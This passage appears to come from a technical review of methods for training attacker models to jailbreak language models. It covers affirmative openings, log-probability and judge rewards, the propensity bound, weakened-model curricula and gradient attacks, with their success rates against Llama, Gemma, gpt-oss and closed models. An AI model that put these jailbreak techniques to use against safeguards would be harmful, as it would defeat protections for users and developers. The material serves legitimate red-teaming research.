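Their first criterion is how often the target shows the behaviour after the opening. They estimated this by starting the target's reply with each candidate, sampling 25 continuations and having a judge score them. The second is how likely the opening is before any optimisation. The standard opening was unnatural for some targets. Llama-3, for example, rarely starts an answer with that opening's first word, and replacing the word with the model's usual one lowered the loss and raised the success rate. The two criteria often conflict, because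 longer openings make the behaviour more likely to follow but are harder to elicit, so the method ranks candidates by a weighted sum. It can also use several openings at once by adding their probabilities inside the logarithm.

With the search method unchanged, the new openings raised success on Llama-3-8B from 16% to 70% when the optimised text followed the original request, and from 14% to 80% when the optimiser wrote the whole prompt. In the whole-prompt setting, success on Gemma-2 rose from 7% to 51%, but 37% of replies still failed to fulfil the request.

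The same judge helped choose the openings and scored the final replies, which could have inflated these gains, although the relative improvements also held under three other judges. AdvPrefix thus reintroduces the judge, but uses it to help choose an opening before optimisation starts rather than to score every attempt. The judge's errors can lead to a bad choice of opening, but the optimiser can't search for new errors.

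### One attacker for many strings

The methods above start a new search for each goal or set of goals. Li and colleagues instead trained an attacker that takes any target string and writes a prompt for it, so most of the search cost falls in training. They call this string elicitation. With $\pi_\theta$ for the attacker and $p$ for the target, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(x\mid y)\big]-\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x)\big].$$

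The first term is the log-probability reward. The second is the attacker's entropy, which is higher when the attacker spreads its probability over many prompts. The third is the fluency term, which penalises prompts to which the target assigns low probability, such as strings of gibberish.

When $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$, the objective has a neat interpretation. By Bayes' rule, $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, so for a given string the three terms add up to

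$$\log p(y)-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(x\mid y)\,\|\,p(x\mid y)\big).$$

The attacker can't change $\log p(y)$, so the best it can do is match $p(x\mid y)$, the posterior distribution over prompts given that the string followed. For example, an ordinary question might lead to a leak once in 2,000 tries, and a strange one every other time. If the target assigns the ordinary question 1,000 times the probability of the strange one, the attacker would produce both equally often. Its prompts can therefore show how a leak might happen in normal use, as well as provide strong attacks.

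The first of three training stages produces a reverse model. Li and colleagues took prompts from a large dataset, recorded the target's replies, and fine-tuned the attacker to predict each prompt from its reply. This data is easy to collect because the target only has to run forwards. The prompts the attacker then generates tend to be on the right topic but seldom make the target produce the exact string.

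The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of attempts instead of numerical rewards. The attacker writes several prompts for the same string, and in each pair the winner $x^w$ is the one that gives the string the higher probability. Training then maximises

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid y)}\right),$$

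where $x^l$ is the loser, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the attacker before the update and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In words, the winner should gain probability relative to the loser. Only the order within a pair matters, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a thousandfold one, and it makes no difference whether the trainer compares probabilities or their logarithms.

DPO alone often settled on telling the target to repeat the string. The third stage, based on an optimisation method called Frank-Wolfe, counters this by running DPO in rounds. In round $i$, the reward is

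$$\log p(y\mid x)-\lambda\log \pi^{(i-1)}(x\mid y),$$

where $\pi^{(i-1)}$ is the average of the attackers from earlier rounds and $\lambda=\beta_1-\beta_2$. Suppose a repetition prompt gives the string a log-probability of −0.1, and the earlier attackers give that prompt −10. A natural lead-in to the string scores only −1.5, but the earlier attackers give it −20. With $\lambda=0.5$, the repetition prompt earns 4.9 and the lead-in 8.5, so the new attacker learns the lead-in. The final attacker is a mixture of the attackers from all the rounds. The name comes from a general recipe that replaces the difficult part of an objective with a straight-line approximation, solves the easier problem, and mixes the answer into the current solution.

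The team found that a fully trained DPO attacker sometimes had so little variety that it worked poorly as a penalty for the next round. In the harmful-content experiments, they instead used the attacker from the second of 15 DPO iterations. Too many iterations could also make the attacker degenerate into gibberish.

### Turning a rubric into strings

Li and colleagues also handle goals written as rubrics. A verifier model reads the target's reply, and the reward is the log-probability that the verifier, rather than the target, gives to the desired answer, such as "Yes" to "Does the reply reveal the code word?" Training the attacker directly on this score averaged −1.13 in a test on ordinary conversations, the same as the reverse model.

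They got better results by splitting the problem between two models. One learns to write replies that satisfy the rubric, and the other uses the string reward to learn to write prompts that make the target produce those replies. This raised the average to −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 for the original prompts from which the rubrics came. A likely reason is that the string reward can measure progress towards a reply the target hasn't yet written, while the verifier can only reward a reply after the target writes it.

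### What the results are worth

The attacker and the main target were both versions of Llama-3.1 8B. The table shows the scores after each stage. Log-probabilities closer to zero are better, and the percentages are calculated with 25 candidate prompts allowed per goal.

| Task | Reverse model | After DPO | Frank-Wolfe mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, average log-probability | −1.229 | −0.922 | −1.150 |
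| Web text, best of several prompts | −0.844 | −0.621 | −0.528 |
| Exact harmful strings | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Harmful requests | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| Hallucinations (rubric) | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Aberrant behaviours (rubric) | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

On web text, DPO gives the best average prompt, but the mixture gives the best single prompt out of several, which is what a tester who can try a few prompts would want. The probability reward made a very large difference on exact harmful strings but very little on the rubric tasks, where most of the performance already came from the reverse model.

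The 98.8% is less alarming than it looks because it mainly measures whether the target will copy text on request. The paper's example prompts, from every round, contain the harmful string and tell the target to repeat it. Some rubric examples have a similar weakness. The aberrant behaviours come from a psychiatric manual, and their prompts ask the target to rewrite a passage in the voice of someone with the trait. One hallucination example is a first-person vampire story that the target continues as fiction.

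For the harmful requests, the string was an affirmative opening. The team also added a Llama-3.1 8B judge to the reward to reduce reward hacking, so the 98% can't be credited to probabilities alone. Even an almost certain opening doesn't guarantee success. In their experiment with a one-billion-parameter attacker, the opening's average log-probability was −0.0019, but the attacker succeeded on only 84% of the requests.

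The comparisons with other methods are also loose. The paper's main table gives 100% on harmful requests, against 56% for the method of Zou and colleagues and 100% for Adaptive Attacks. But the 56% comes from Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper, which attacked Llama-2 on a different set of requests. Li and colleagues also made their 5,000 harmful training examples by having a model imitate items from the test sets, so these tests provide little evidence about goals unlike the ones in training.

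The attacker needs probabilities from only one model and can then use the resulting prompts on others. On harmful requests, prompts trained on Llama-3.1 8B succeeded 98% of the time on the larger Llama-3.3 70B, 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16% on GPT-4o when sent as ordinary user messages. The reverse model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations that may include human jailbreaks. With synthetic conversations instead, success stayed at 100% on Llama-3.1 8B but dropped to 8% on GPT-4o and zero on Claude. The probability reward seems able to make up for the missing human jailbreaks on Llama-3.1 8B, which supplied the probabilities, but not on the closed models.

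### Other wordings, long strings and hidden reasoning

Even a string that is a genuine leak is only one of many possible wordings. Suppose one prompt gives "The code word is HERON" a probability of 0.01 and all other leaking replies a total of 0.30, while another prompt gives them 0.05 and 0.01. The reward is higher for the second prompt, at −3.0 against −4.6, although the first leaks about five times as often. Adding up several strings, as AdvPrefix does, helps. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which is about training models to reason, instead takes the best score among approved wordings. Neither method helps with a wording that nobody listed. The propensity bound, which the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes as a lower bound that gives a smoother reward, draws its completions from a separate proposal model instead of a fixed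 list.

The sum of log-probabilities also depends on the string's length. Five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give −3.47, while 44 tokens at 0.9 each give −4.64, so the longer string scores lower even though each of its tokens is more likely. Length doesn't affect comparisons within a GRPO group or a DPO pair, where every prompt is scored on the same string, but it matters when a trainer compares goals, sets a success threshold or adds a fluency term with a fixed weight.

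Dividing a string's log-probability by its number of tokens puts strings of different lengths on the same scale, but it can hide a refusal. If the first token has a probability of 0.0001 and the next 43 have 0.99 each, the average log-probability is −0.22, equivalent to a probability of 0.80 per token, even though the target would produce the whole string only about once in 15,000 tries.

Targets that reason before they answer are harder to deal with. If $z$ is the hidden reasoning, the probability of the string is a sum over everything the target might have thought first:

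$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

The trainer can't list every $z$, so the target still has to generate some reasoning. *GeneralThinker* (2026), another method for training reasoning models, scores the correct answer after each sampled piece of reasoning. In red-teaming, a single sample may be badly misleading. Suppose three out of four samples end in a decision to refuse, after which the string has a probability of $10^{-6}$, and after the fourth it has a probability of 0.2. The average probability is 0.05, and its logarithm is −3.0, but the average of the four logarithms is −10.8. As Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain, averaging the logarithms underestimates the quantity of interest. When they need a more precise measurement, they average the probabilities over as many as 32 samples before taking the logarithm.

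More samples won't help much if the target leaks only after a rare line of reasoning. If one sample in a thousand contains that reasoning, 32 samples will miss it about 97% of the time, and the trainer again has to wait for a rare event.

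## How can training start when the target almost never shows the behaviour?

If one in a thousand of the attacker's prompts makes the target leak the code word, a group of 64 prompts contains no leak with probability $0.999^{64}$, or about 94%. All 64 rewards are then zero, and the group gives GRPO no training signal. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates. The last column assumes a training run of 400 such groups, the length used in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026).

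| Success rate per prompt | Groups of 64 with no success | Expected successes in 400 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52.6% | 256 |
| 0.1% | 93.8% | 26 |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 2.6 |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 0.26 |

At the lowest rate, about three runs in four would end without a success. At a 0.1% success rate, increasing the group size to 256 prompts lowers the share of groups without a success from 94% to 77%, but each success still takes 1,000 queries on average.

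Judge errors make this worse. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, 47% of groups of 64 replies will contain at least one such error, and the attacker will learn mostly from those errors. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of odd model behaviours, reports that automated searches often exploit gaps in a rubric, especially when the behaviour is hard to elicit. Its first judge for self-harm, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful.

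### The propensity bound

Rewarding the log-probability of a fixed string lets training start before the target has shown the behaviour, but the trainer has to guess the wording in advance. A June 2025 report from the non-profit research lab Transluce, *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced the propensity bound (PRBO), which replaces the fixed string with sampled completions. For each prompt, the trainer samples a completion from a proposal distribution, such as a copy of the target with weakened refusals, that shows the behaviour more often than the target does. The judge scores the completion, and the trainer corrects the score for how likely the real target was to write the same text.

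Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the target's probability for completion $y$ after prompt $x$, $q(y\mid x)$ the proposal's probability, $S(x,y)$ the judge's score and $\lambda$ the weight of that score. The derivation starts from

$$V(x)=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\big].$$

The exponential makes a high score count for far more than a low one. If a leak scores 1, any other reply scores 0 and $\lambda=10$, one leak counts as much as 22,000 other replies. $V$ therefore rises when the target shows the behaviour more often or more fully.

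The average over the target's replies is a sum over all possible completions. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q$ turns it into an average over the proposal's replies:

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda S}=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,e^{\lambda S}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,e^{\lambda S}\right].$$

This needs $q$ to give some probability to every completion the target could write. If it misses some, the right-hand side is smaller, which does no damage to a lower bound. The last step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

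$$V(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\lambda S(x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\big].$$

The expression inside the brackets, computed on a single sampled completion, is the reward that Burzyński and colleagues give as Transluce's original PRBO. It also fits the summary of the Transluce report on 3Blue1Brown's recruiting page, *3b1b Talent*, which describes the PRBO as a lower bound on "how often and how much" a model's responses satisfy the criteria.

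In the code-word case, suppose only one completion counts as a leak. The target writes it with probability 0.001, the proposal always writes it, and $\lambda=10$. The bound is $10+\log 0.001-\log 1=3.09$, close to the true value of $\log(0.999+0.001\,e^{10})=3.14$. If the attacker finds a prompt that doubles the target's leak probability to 0.002, the reward rises by $\log 2$, or 0.69. That gain appears in the reward immediately, even though a group of 64 ordinary samples would still contain no leak 88% of the time.

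For even rarer leaks, the bound is loose in a way that helps training. At a leak probability of one in a million, $V$ is only 0.02, and doubling the probability barely changes it. The bound is much lower, at −3.8, but doubling the probability raises it by 0.69. The attacker therefore gets as much credit for going from one in a million to two in a million as for going from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### What the proposal has to get right

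The bound is exact when the proposal is the target's own distribution tilted towards high scores, with each completion's probability proportional to $p(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda S}$. In the code-word case, this proposal would leak 95.7% of the time, and every sample, leak or refusal, would earn exactly 3.14.

With a real proposal, the reward is noisy because completions vary and trainers usually draw only one per prompt. Suppose the proposal leaks 80% of the time and otherwise gives the target's standard refusal. A sampled leak gets a reward of 3.32 and a sampled refusal gets 1.61, so the average is 2.97 and the standard deviation is 0.68. Doubling the target's leak probability raises the average by only 0.55, which is less than one standard deviation. If the trainer compares two prompts, one twice as likely as the other to make the target leak, the worse prompt scores higher about a fifth of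 the time.

A proposal can be poor because it seldom shows the behaviour. In the extreme case, the proposal is the target itself, so the two log-probabilities cancel and the reward is the ordinary judge score times $\lambda$. The average reward is then 0.01 instead of 3.14, and almost every sample has a reward of zero.

The proposal can also be poor because it shows the behaviour in words the target wouldn't use. Suppose the target leaks the word in a plain sentence 30% of the time, but the proposal always puts it in a rhyme that the target would write once in a billion tries. The true value is 8.8, but the reward is −10.7. Worse, the attacker can raise its reward by finding prompts that make the rhyme more likely, even if the target leaks less often overall.

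The correction is a sum over tokens, so longer completions increase both the mismatch and the noise. If the target gives each token of a 500-token reply 10% less probability than the proposal does, the correction is −53, which would far outweigh a judge score worth at most 10. Transluce's later implementation used at most 64 token log-probabilities, whereas Burzyński and colleagues counted every token. Leaving tokens out should reduce the noise, but the missing terms are negative on average, so the result may no longer be a lower bound.

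A tester who wants the rate itself can average the reweighted scores directly, without using Jensen's inequality. This is importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, applies it using deliberately unsafe versions of the target. The method can estimate a harmful-output probability of about $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples, when 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful output. Its estimates match those from brute-force sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Drawing hundreds of samples is practical for measuring one prompt but takes a lot of compute in a training loop that tries thousands. With only one sample per prompt, a reweighted score can be very large or almost zero, and taking the logarithm keeps it in a range the optimiser can use.

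### Adding a reply from the real target

A proposal chosen to help at the start of training can become a hindrance once the attacker has prompts that work. In September 2025, Transluce therefore introduced a combined reward, which also samples a natural reply $y_p$ from the target. For the natural reply the proposal and the target are the same model, so there is no correction. The reward takes the better of the two:

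$$\max\big\{\lambda S(x,y_q)+\log p(y_q\mid x)-\log q(y_q\mid x),\;\;\lambda S(x,y_p)\big\}-\log 2.$$

Subtracting $\log 2$ keeps this a lower bound. If $A$ and $B$ are the exponentials of the two terms, each averages at most $e^{V}$, so their mean $(A+B)/2$ does too. Half the larger of $A$ and $B$ can't exceed that mean, so it also averages at most $e^{V}$. Its logarithm is the larger of the two terms minus $\log 2$, and Jensen's inequality then gives the bound as before.

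With the rhyming proposal, the combined reward averages 2.3 instead of −10.7, because the target's own plain leaks now count. With the good proposal from the first example, the combined reward is slightly worse, at about 2.4 instead of 3.09. Under GRPO, the subtraction makes no difference if it applies to every prompt in the group. It can have a small effect in Transluce's released code, which uses the combined reward only when the natural reply scores above a threshold.

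### What Transluce found with it

Transluce used the PRBO to train attackers against open-weight models, including Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to 3Blue1Brown, the attackers wrote realistic prompts that revealed previously unknown behaviours of concern, including encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming messages. In one such case, described by Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the attacker simulated an anxious and depressed user, and a Qwen model advised the user to injure themselves.

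A discovery like this is useful whichever reward led to it. Schwettmann points out that it doesn't show how likely the situation is in real use. The PRBO can't show this either, because it bounds the target's behaviour after a given prompt. A list of discoveries also doesn't show that the PRBO finds more than another reward would have. Showing that requires runs with different rewards on the same behaviours, and the later work with weakened targets includes some.

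### Adding a weakened copy's score

A weakened copy of the target can help without using any probabilities. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*AUTO-RT*, 2025) fine-tune the target on toxic data to produce a degraded copy, then send each attack to both models. An attack earns one point for each model that gives a harmful reply, so it earns a point even if it works only on the degraded copy. They assume that an attack that works on the target nearly always works on the degraded copy too, and report that their experiments support this.

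The extra point gives GRPO, or the PPO that Liu and colleagues used, differences in reward to learn from when the target refuses everything. But it can also change which attack scores best. Suppose one prompt always makes the degraded copy leak but never the target, while another makes the copy leak half the time and the target 30% of the time. The first averages 1.0 and the second 0.8, so training favours the prompt that never works on the target. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward lacks the mathematical form that would rule this out, and they rely on choosing the right amount of degradation.

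To choose a degraded copy of the target, they make a series of copies, each more degraded than the last, and try the same attacks on all of them. Suppose five copies give the results safe, safe, leak, safe, leak. The third copy leaked even though the fourth, more degraded copy did not. They call the first copy where this happens the first inverse. They then compute how often each copy is the first inverse across many attacks, and use the last copy before that rate rises sharply. Beyond that point, a copy's failures are presumably a poorer guide to where the target is weak.

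On held-out harmful requests, their attacker succeeded 56.4% of the time against Vicuna 7B and 13.5% against the more cautious Llama 2 7B Chat. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 32.0% and 0.5%. These figures average the 100 attack strategies that did best on the test requests, which inflates the rates for every method. They also don't isolate the degraded copy's contribution, because the full method also stops an attempt early and penalizes it when the prompt strays from the goal or repeats an earlier strategy.

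Liu and colleagues describe the method as black-box because the attacker needs only text replies. But making a degraded copy of the target requires its weights, or at least a fine-tuning service, unless another model is used instead.

### Removing the help in stages

Burzyński and colleagues also use weakened copies, but the attacker faces only one at a time, and the last stage uses the unmodified target. They call this a curriculum of models. The reward is the judge's score throughout, so the method needs no log-probabilities, but making the copies requires access to the target's weights.

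They first fine-tune the target to comply with harmful requests, storing the change as a separate set of adjustments to the weights, $\Delta W$. Adding only part of that change gives a target of intermediate difficulty:

$$W_k=W_0+\frac{k}{K}\,\Delta W,\qquad k=K,\,K-1,\dots,0.$$

With the default $K=5$, the attacker starts against a target with the full change and then faces versions with 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and none of it. It moves on whenever the average score in the latest group reaches 60 out of 100. In the illustrated run, the reward drops each time the attacker moves on and then recovers.

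In the code-word case, the first target might leak the code word in response to half of the attacker's prompts, so almost every group would contain both successes and failures. By the time the attacker reaches the real target, its prompts have changed enough that some of them work there too. The curriculum depends on some of the prompts that work on one version also working on the next. When the team used only two steps, reducing the strength of the change from 100% to 50% and then to zero, all three runs reached the real target and then failed. Five steps and ten steps worked about equally well.

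The threshold for moving on mattered less. Any value from 40 to 90 gave good results, though runs took nearly twice as long to reach the real target at 90 as at 60. At 20, one of the three runs got stuck before reaching it. A KL penalty weight of 2, four times the default, stopped two of the three runs. With no penalty, scores did not drop, but two runs lost almost all variety. All these tests used one behaviour and one target, with three runs per setting.

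The experiments concerned instructions for making chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. The attacker was Qwen3.5-9B, and the targets were Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A copy of gpt-oss-120b judged the replies. A reply scored zero unless it was on target, technically sound and realistic. If it was all three, it earned a sixth of the marks for each of six further criteria it met. Only full marks counted as success in the evaluation. A second check set the reward to zero if the attacker's prompt contained part of the answer or asked for fiction.

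### One behaviour at a time

To find behaviours that were rare but possible for the main comparison, Burzyński and colleagues sampled about 5,100 attacks per behaviour from an attacker that had learned not to refuse the task but had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. They kept the behaviours that these attacks never elicited from the real target but often elicited from the weakened one. With no successes in 5,100 attempts, the true success rate of those attacks is probably below 0.06%, so at least 96% of groups of 64 attacks would contain no full success.

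Direct RL, the baseline, trained its attacker against the real target from the start. The attacker began with the same light fine-tuning to reduce refusals, because without it the attacker often refused to write attacks and learned nothing. The other two methods started without this fine-tuning. The table also includes the later experiments, in which one attacker trained on eight behaviours and was then tested on 39 new ones.

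| Target | Test | Direct RL | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, no reasoning | Four hard behaviours, one attacker each | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | Four hard behaviours, one attacker each | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Four hard behaviours, one attacker each | 4% | under 0.1% | 45% |
| Gemma 4, no reasoning | 39 held-out behaviours, one shared attacker | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
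| gpt-oss-120b | 39 held-out behaviours, one shared attacker | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

The percentages are the share of single attempts that succeeded, averaged over behaviours and three training runs. On the hard behaviours, the curriculum had the highest mean in all 12 combinations of behaviour and target. But its results varied widely. Against Gemma without reasoning, its success rate was 50% on one behaviour and below 1% on two others, and some runs never succeeded. The judge also supplied the training reward, and other judges that re-scored a sample were stricter on gpt-oss-120b's replies.

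Another test supports the idea that the curriculum helps because it deals with sparse reward. The team ran the four behaviours chosen for Gemma against gpt-oss-120b, which resists them less. Direct RL succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on three of them, about as well as the curriculum or slightly better. It never succeeded on the fourth, where the curriculum reached 71%. The easier targets add little if the attacker can find some early successes on its own.

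### Why the PRBO failed on single behaviours

These results surprised Burzyński and colleagues, who had seen the PRBO do well in the shared-attacker experiments. They noticed that in 40 of the 48 single-behaviour PRBO runs, the attacker never stopped refusing to write attacks, and none of those 40 attackers succeeded.

They tested two explanations on one explosive, with gpt-oss-120b as the target. In that setting, the curriculum had succeeded 61% of the time and the PRBO had never succeeded.

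| PRBO setup | Attacker refusals at the end | Success in the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, groups of 64 | 98–100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Attacker fine-tuned not to refuse | 0% | 7.8%, 0%, 0% |
| Groups of 256 | 98–100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Removing the refusals wasn't enough, so refusal can't be the whole explanation. The larger groups were supposed to give steadier updates, but the team shortened those runs to limit the cost, cutting two from 400 steps to 100 and the third to 200. The attacker therefore had far fewer updates in which to improve, so the test is weak evidence of what larger groups would do over a full run.

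Noise in the likelihood correction may be part of the problem. When every prompt in a group is a refusal, the curriculum gives them all a reward of zero. Under the PRBO, the judge's score is also the same for all of them, but the correction still varies between samples, and GRPO's standardisation scales these differences up to unit variance. Neither test addresses this, and counting the correction over every token would make it worse.

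Against gpt-oss-120b, on three of the four hard behaviours, the PRBO attackers drew replies that met at least one of the six content criteria 86% to 98% of the time, but almost never all six. Averages that high are possible only if all three runs for each behaviour contributed, making nine runs in total. The attacker had stopped refusing in only eight runs, so at least one attacker that was still refusing must have drawn on-topic replies. The paper also shows a reply that received full marks to a prompt in which the attacker refused.

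The weight $\lambda$ is another weak point. The team tried 17 combinations of reward type, threshold and $\lambda$ on a separate behaviour, and 15 of them produced no successes. The combined reward reached a 19.9% success rate with $\lambda=1.1$, but 0% with 0.9 and 0.8% with 1.3. The 19.9% could be a lucky run, and the main PRBO experiments all relied on that setting. The team's version also used a different proposal and smaller groups than Transluce's. The failures are therefore evidence against this implementation on hard single behaviours, but only weak evidence against PRBO in general.

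### Several behaviours at once

With eight training behaviours, the order reversed, and the PRBO had the highest average on both the training and the held-out behaviours, for both targets. The attacker stopped refusing in all the PRBO runs. Each update now used four groups of 64 prompts, and each prompt was compared only with others for the same behaviour. The curriculum kept a separate difficulty level for each behaviour, so the attacker could train against the real target on one behaviour and still train against a weakened copy on another.

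Transluce's September 2025 work, which trained one attacker on 48 such behaviours, had suggested that a mixed set acts as a natural curriculum, because what the attacker learns from the easy behaviours helps with the harder ones. This would also explain the PRBO's recovery. The easy behaviours could teach the attacker to stop refusing, which had rarely happened when the PRBO was used on a single hard behaviour. The PRBO could then guide the attacker on behaviours where the target still seldom complied.

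The direct RL results fit this explanation on one target and only partly on the other. Many of the behaviours could already be elicited from gpt-oss-120b without RL, and direct RL against that model averaged 56.4% on held-out behaviours, slightly above the curriculum's 54.3% and 6.4 points below the PRBO. Against Gemma, two of the three direct runs had almost no success even when training on eight behaviours. A multi-behaviour run cost about $200, compared with $50 for a single behaviour, so a tester with several related goals may do better to train on them together, and to try the ordinary judge reward before building a proposal or a series of weakened targets.

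## When is a black-box reward better than a logit-based one?

A trainer who can only send prompts and read replies has to score completions. If the trainer can also read the target's probabilities, the reward can use them, but this isn't always worth doing. The table compares the log-probability of a fixed string, a judge's score for sampled completions, and the PRBO, which adds a likelihood correction to a judge's score.

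| | Fixed-string log-probability | Judged completions | PRBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Target's probability for text the trainer supplies | Target's completions only | Target's probability for supplied text, plus a proposal model |
| Density of signal | Every prompt gets its own score from the start | Almost all zeros when the behaviour is rare | Dense if the proposal often shows the behaviour |
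| Variance | None for a given prompt, unless the target reasons first | High when each prompt gets one reply | Depends on which completion the proposal writes, and grows with its length |
| Cost per update | One pass over the string for each prompt | Target writes a reply and the judge reads it | Proposal writes a reply, the judge reads it, and both models score it |
| Closeness to the behaviour | One wording, or a short list | Anything the judge's criterion covers | Anything the criterion covers, provided the proposal writes it in words the target might use |
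| Exposure to judge error | None in the reward | Full | Full for text the target readily writes |

The difference in variance can be large. Suppose one prompt makes the target leak the code word 5% of the time and another 10%. With a perfect judge, the trainer needs about 220 replies to each prompt for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Training can use far fewer replies per prompt because errors average out over many updates, but each update is noisy. The fixed-string reward has no sampling noise, though it may rank the two prompts in the wrong order.

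The fixed-string reward needs no judge only because someone has already decided which words count. The PRBO leaves the wording open, so it still needs a judge, and the likelihood correction doesn't remove the judge's mistakes. In the earlier example with $\lambda=10$, a real leak that the target writes with probability 0.001 and the proposal with probability 0.8 gets a reward of 3.32. If the judge mistakes a particular polite refusal for a hint, and both models are equally likely to write that refusal, the correction is zero and the refusal gets the full 10. If the proposal writes it more than about 30% of the time after some prompt, that prompt gets a higher average reward than the one that produces real leaks.

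### The same optimiser with two objectives

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, used the same search method to compare a fixed affirmative opening with a judge-scored objective. They searched for a separate attack for each request instead of training an attacker model, and used gradients from the target's weights in both conditions. Their results are therefore evidence about what to optimise, but give little indication of how much a trainer loses without access to probabilities.

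Their objective is the expected judge score over the target's own replies. To improve it, they collect a few completions $y_1,\dots,y_K$, score each one, and follow

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big]\nabla_x\log p(y_i\mid x).$$

The bracketed term compares each completion's score with the average of the others, so the search makes the target more likely to write completions that score above average and less likely to write the rest. The fixed-string objective is the special case in which the only completion is the chosen opening, with a reward of 1.

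The pool has up to four members: the affirmative opening, extended by the target; one random reply; the target's most likely reply; and a harmful reply from earlier in the search, once there is one. The opening always scores at least 0.5. In the code-word case, if the other two replies are refusals that score 0, the opening has a weight of 0.5 and each refusal has −0.25, ignoring a small constant the team adds for stability, so the search begins much like the fixed-string method. If the random reply then leaks the word and scores 1, its weight is 0.75, the opening's weight falls to zero, and the remaining refusal's falls to −0.75. From then on, the search optimizes toward the leak the target produced.

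The team tested this on 200 HarmBench requests with two search methods. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from Zou and colleagues, changes one token of the attack at a time. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adjusts all the tokens at once, treating them as continuous. The table gives the share of requests for which the target's most likely reply, up to 512 tokens long, counted as harmful.

| Target | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judged | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, judged |
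|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The judged objective did better in all ten comparisons. But the same HarmBench classifier, based on Llama 2 13B, supplied the reward for the judged GCG attacks and scored every result in the table. Some of GCG's average gain of 25 points could therefore come from judge hacking. The PGD attacks are a better test because their reward came from a different HarmBench judge, based on Mistral 7B.

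For PGD, Geisler and colleagues also report both judges' scores for replies cut off at 128 tokens, the length used during the search. Averaged over the five targets, the judged objective led by 18 points under the judge that supplied the reward, but by only 9 under the other. On Llama 3, the fixed opening did better under the second judge, by 55% to 48%. When the second judge read 512 tokens, the judged objective's average lead was 16 points. That judge often gives short replies a score of zero, so part of the gap between the judges at 128 tokens may come from its tendency to fail unfinished text. Most of the advantage seems to remain under a different judge, although two judges from the same benchmark may share mistakes.

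The team looked at randomly chosen successes and saw no systematic problem with the judge. However, one listed success, a reply to a request about illegal file-sharing, begins by advising the user to choose legal content and avoid copyrighted material.

### How much a better string helps

A poor choice of string could make the approach look worse than it is, so Geisler and colleagues also tried openings from AdvPrefix, Zhu and colleagues' method for picking openings to suit the target model. They attacked Llama 3 8B and a version defended with circuit breakers, which is training meant to interrupt harmful replies as the model writes them.

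| Objective | Opening | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | Standard | 35% | 2% |
| Fixed string | AdvPrefix | 70% | 14% |
| Judged | Standard | 73% | 23% |
| Judged | AdvPrefix | 81% | 48% |

Changing the string closed nearly all of the gap between the two objectives on the undefended model, but much less of it on the defended one. The AdvPrefix openings came from the undefended model, so they may have suited the defended one poorly. However, optimization with the judged objective started from the same openings and reached 48%, and it could shift to other replies when the opening stopped being useful.

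The paper's abstract gives 50% for the defended model, from searches that started with harmful replies the undefended model had already produced. The 50% covers only the requests on which the earlier attack had succeeded, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2%.

In an ablation with GCG on Llama 3, adding a random reply to the fixed opening barely changed the success rate (35% to 36%), and extending the opening to 128 tokens gave 34%. Keeping a harmful reply from earlier in the search raised the rate to 56%, and adding the target's most likely reply raised it to 73%. Judged samples seem to help little when most are refusals, and much more once the search has found a harmful reply to build on.

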